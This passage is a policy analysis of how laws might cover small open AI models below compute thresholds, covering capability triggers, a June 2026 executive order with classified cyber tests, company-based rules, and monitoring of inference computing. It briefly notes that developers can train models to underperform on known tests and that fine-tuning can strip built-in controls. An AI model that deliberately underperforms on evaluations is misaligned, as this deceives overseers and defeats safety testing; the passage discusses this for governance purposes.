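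Heim and Koessler discuss a related measure, effective compute, which adjusts for the efficiency of training methods. At the same rate, methods have become about 38 times as efficient since mid-2023, so the model's 4.8 × 10^22 operations are equivalent to about 1.8 × 10^24 operations with mid-2023 methods. The adjusted total is still below the European threshold because the adjustment covers general improvements in methods but not what the model learned from its teacher. Effective compute is also much harder to measure than ordinary compute.

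#### A capability trigger

A capability trigger is the only one of these rules based directly on whether the model is dangerous. A good test would identify a model that could do serious harm, however little compute its developer had used. Developers whose models could not do such harm would have no further obligations.

Someone has to run the tests, though. A law could require every developer to test every model, which would bring back the cost problem, or it could give the work to a government laboratory, which would have to choose among thousands of models. Tests can also miss abilities, because a developer can train a model to do badly on a known test. Even if a model passes at release, a user can later add abilities by fine-tuning it, and it may become dangerous when someone connects it to better tools.

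### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, is a working example of a capability trigger. It contains no threshold for compute, parameters, cost or revenue. The order gave several agencies 60 days to create classified tests of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that also defends government networks, decides whether each model qualifies after consulting other officials.

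The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement. According to an analysis by Just Security, a website on national security law, the administration could not lawfully have imposed one without a statute.

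#### How it has worked so far

Little is public about the framework, which the administration finished on time but has not released. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the text, and the government then produced an index of its records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the index lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, which the government withheld in full. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government refused despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. The NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" models, but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

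The framework may be less voluntary than it appears. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public use until 1 July. Two weeks after the controls began, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that other developers will now expect similar treatment if they refuse to cooperate. The Center often criticizes the administration, but OpenAI confirmed the government's request.

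The main weakness of this trigger is secrecy, because a developer can calculate its training compute but cannot run a classified test. WSGR Data Advisor, a blog from the law firm Wilson Sonsini, notes that the order doesn't define advanced cyber capabilities, sets no deadline for the government's answer and gives developers little opportunity to contest a decision. In the LessWrong discussion *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, one contributor objected that researchers would not know whether the order covered the model they were training.

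Some secrecy is reasonable, because it makes the tests harder to game. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but adding a public screen, based on compute or capability, that tells developers whether to expect a review. A compute threshold would then serve again as the first step, the role Heim and Koessler gave it.

#### Could it cover a small open model?

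The text of the order does not exclude small open models. If the 8-billion-parameter model did well enough in the NSA's tests, the director could designate it.

Three people familiar with the White House's AI vetting framework said it would not apply to open-weight models, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, described the exemption as covering American companies' open models. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that only closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities were subject to review, but that open models might have to undergo it later if their abilities jumped.

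If these reports are right, the administration uses a capability trigger for closed models but exempts open ones because of how they are released. The exemption makes some sense while open models trail closed ones, because the government will already have seen a stronger closed model. But it removes the main advantage of a capability trigger, which is detecting dangerous models in unexpected places. Seeing a model early also matters more when it is open, because the developer can't withdraw it after release.

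Even without the exemption, the order would probably not cover this model. Its developer would have to volunteer, and a small team has little reason to contact the NSA. The tests measure only cyber abilities, so a small model that was unusually helpful with biological weapons would not qualify. The small models in Fort's tests needed a lot of help to explain known flaws, so a recent 8-billion-parameter model is unlikely to be close to the leading closed ones.

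### Rules for companies

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating the developer instead of the model in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025). They would place duties on the few companies that do the most advanced work, identified by a measure such as total spending on AI research and development. Many of the risks come from how a company works, such as protecting its models' parameters badly or using a powerful model internally long before releasing it. A rule for companies can address those risks without specifying which models it covers. It also keeps working if developers move their spending from one large training run to reinforcement learning or synthetic data.

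The state laws and the FRONTIER Act partly follow this idea by using revenue and spending tests, but they apply those tests only to developers of frontier models. A law based entirely on the company could require a large developer to assess everything it publishes.

Whether such a law covers the 8-billion-parameter model depends on who made it. The law would apply if the frontier model's developer also made the smaller model, and the extra work would be modest. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss-120b describes tests the company ran on an open model below the thresholds before release, though no law required it to, which shows that a large company can do such testing.

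To make this model, an outsider would have to buy 1 trillion tokens from the teacher's developer, which would cost $10 million at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens. The full version of the example would therefore probably come from the teacher's developer or a well-funded competitor, and a spending test set low enough could cover both. But that test would miss cheaper methods. Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 32B on 1,000 worked solutions for very little money, and anyone can do the same with an 8-billion-parameter model.

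Company rules also depend on jurisdiction. A Chinese laboratory may spend enough to meet the test, but an American regulator could do little if the laboratory ignored the law and put its model's weights online. A spending test would also exempt a small company that made the first dangerous specialised model, for the same reason that a compute threshold would.

### Rules on use and on computing at the time of use

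A law can also regulate what people do with a model. Executive Order 14409 partly does this by telling the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI for computer crimes, identity fraud and wire fraud. The laws against these crimes apply whatever the model's size and cost its developer nothing. Laws of this kind suit the harms that small models are most likely to cause now, such as scams and fake sexual images, because each crime has a victim who can complain and an offender the police may find. They are a weak defence against a catastrophe, as supporters of SB 1047 argued.

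Regulators could instead monitor the computing people use to run models. *Beyond Training* assesses twenty ways to monitor, verify or control this computing, and finds that companies already use the basic technology for fifteen of them. For example, a cloud company could check its customers' identities or record unusual use. But the ratings apply only to models that large commercial providers run, not to models on someone's own computer, and fine-tuning can remove any controls built into a model.

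An inference threshold would face the same problem at a smaller scale. If someone used the 8-billion-parameter model to write a million fraudulent messages of 1,000 tokens each, the work would take:

2 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^9 = 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP

One A100 could do that in about 14 hours at top speed. A threshold low enough to cover it would also cover many ordinary businesses, and enforcing it would mean inspecting private computers. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) adds that such a threshold would depend on how someone uses a model as well as on the model, so its developer could not know in advance whether the law applied. It also notes that a model as capable as GPT-4 might be unable to make good use of 100,000 times its normal computation, so a small model cannot match a frontier model just by running for longer.

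Monitoring by cloud companies is therefore more useful against large open models, which few people can run at home. It also reduces privacy, because watching how people use a model reveals far more about them than recording that a company trained one.

### Keeping the threshold and adding tests

Lawmakers can combine a compute threshold with other rules. In comments to California's working group on frontier AI, the Institute for Law & AI recommended adding tiers of duties, exemptions and more than one definition of a covered model. It called capability tests a particularly promising addition.

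For small open models, the most practical additions are probably a government testing programme and a duty on large developers to test, before publication, any open model they distil from their own frontier models. The duty would cover the companies best able to make capable small models, and it would cost students and start-ups nothing.

A government laboratory could then test popular small models from everyone else, without requiring their developers to file any forms. AISI's long runs with GLM-5.2 on a simulated network cost $46 each. At that price, ten runs on each of the 324 models that Epoch AI knew of above 10^23 FLOP would cost about $150,000, and a small model would cost less per run. Skilled staff would cost more than the computing, particularly for biology, where good tests need specialists and sometimes a real laboratory. The government laboratory should publish at least a summary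 of its findings. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), on how to strengthen the June order, argues that the public should be able to rely on verifiable evidence about AI instead of trusting institutions.

Such tests would come after release, too late to stop the first copies from spreading. Defenders could still learn from them what to prepare for, and legislators would get the evidence that Newsom asked for when he vetoed SB 1047. Downloads are only a rough guide to which models to test, because one person with an obscure model could do as much harm as someone with a popular one.
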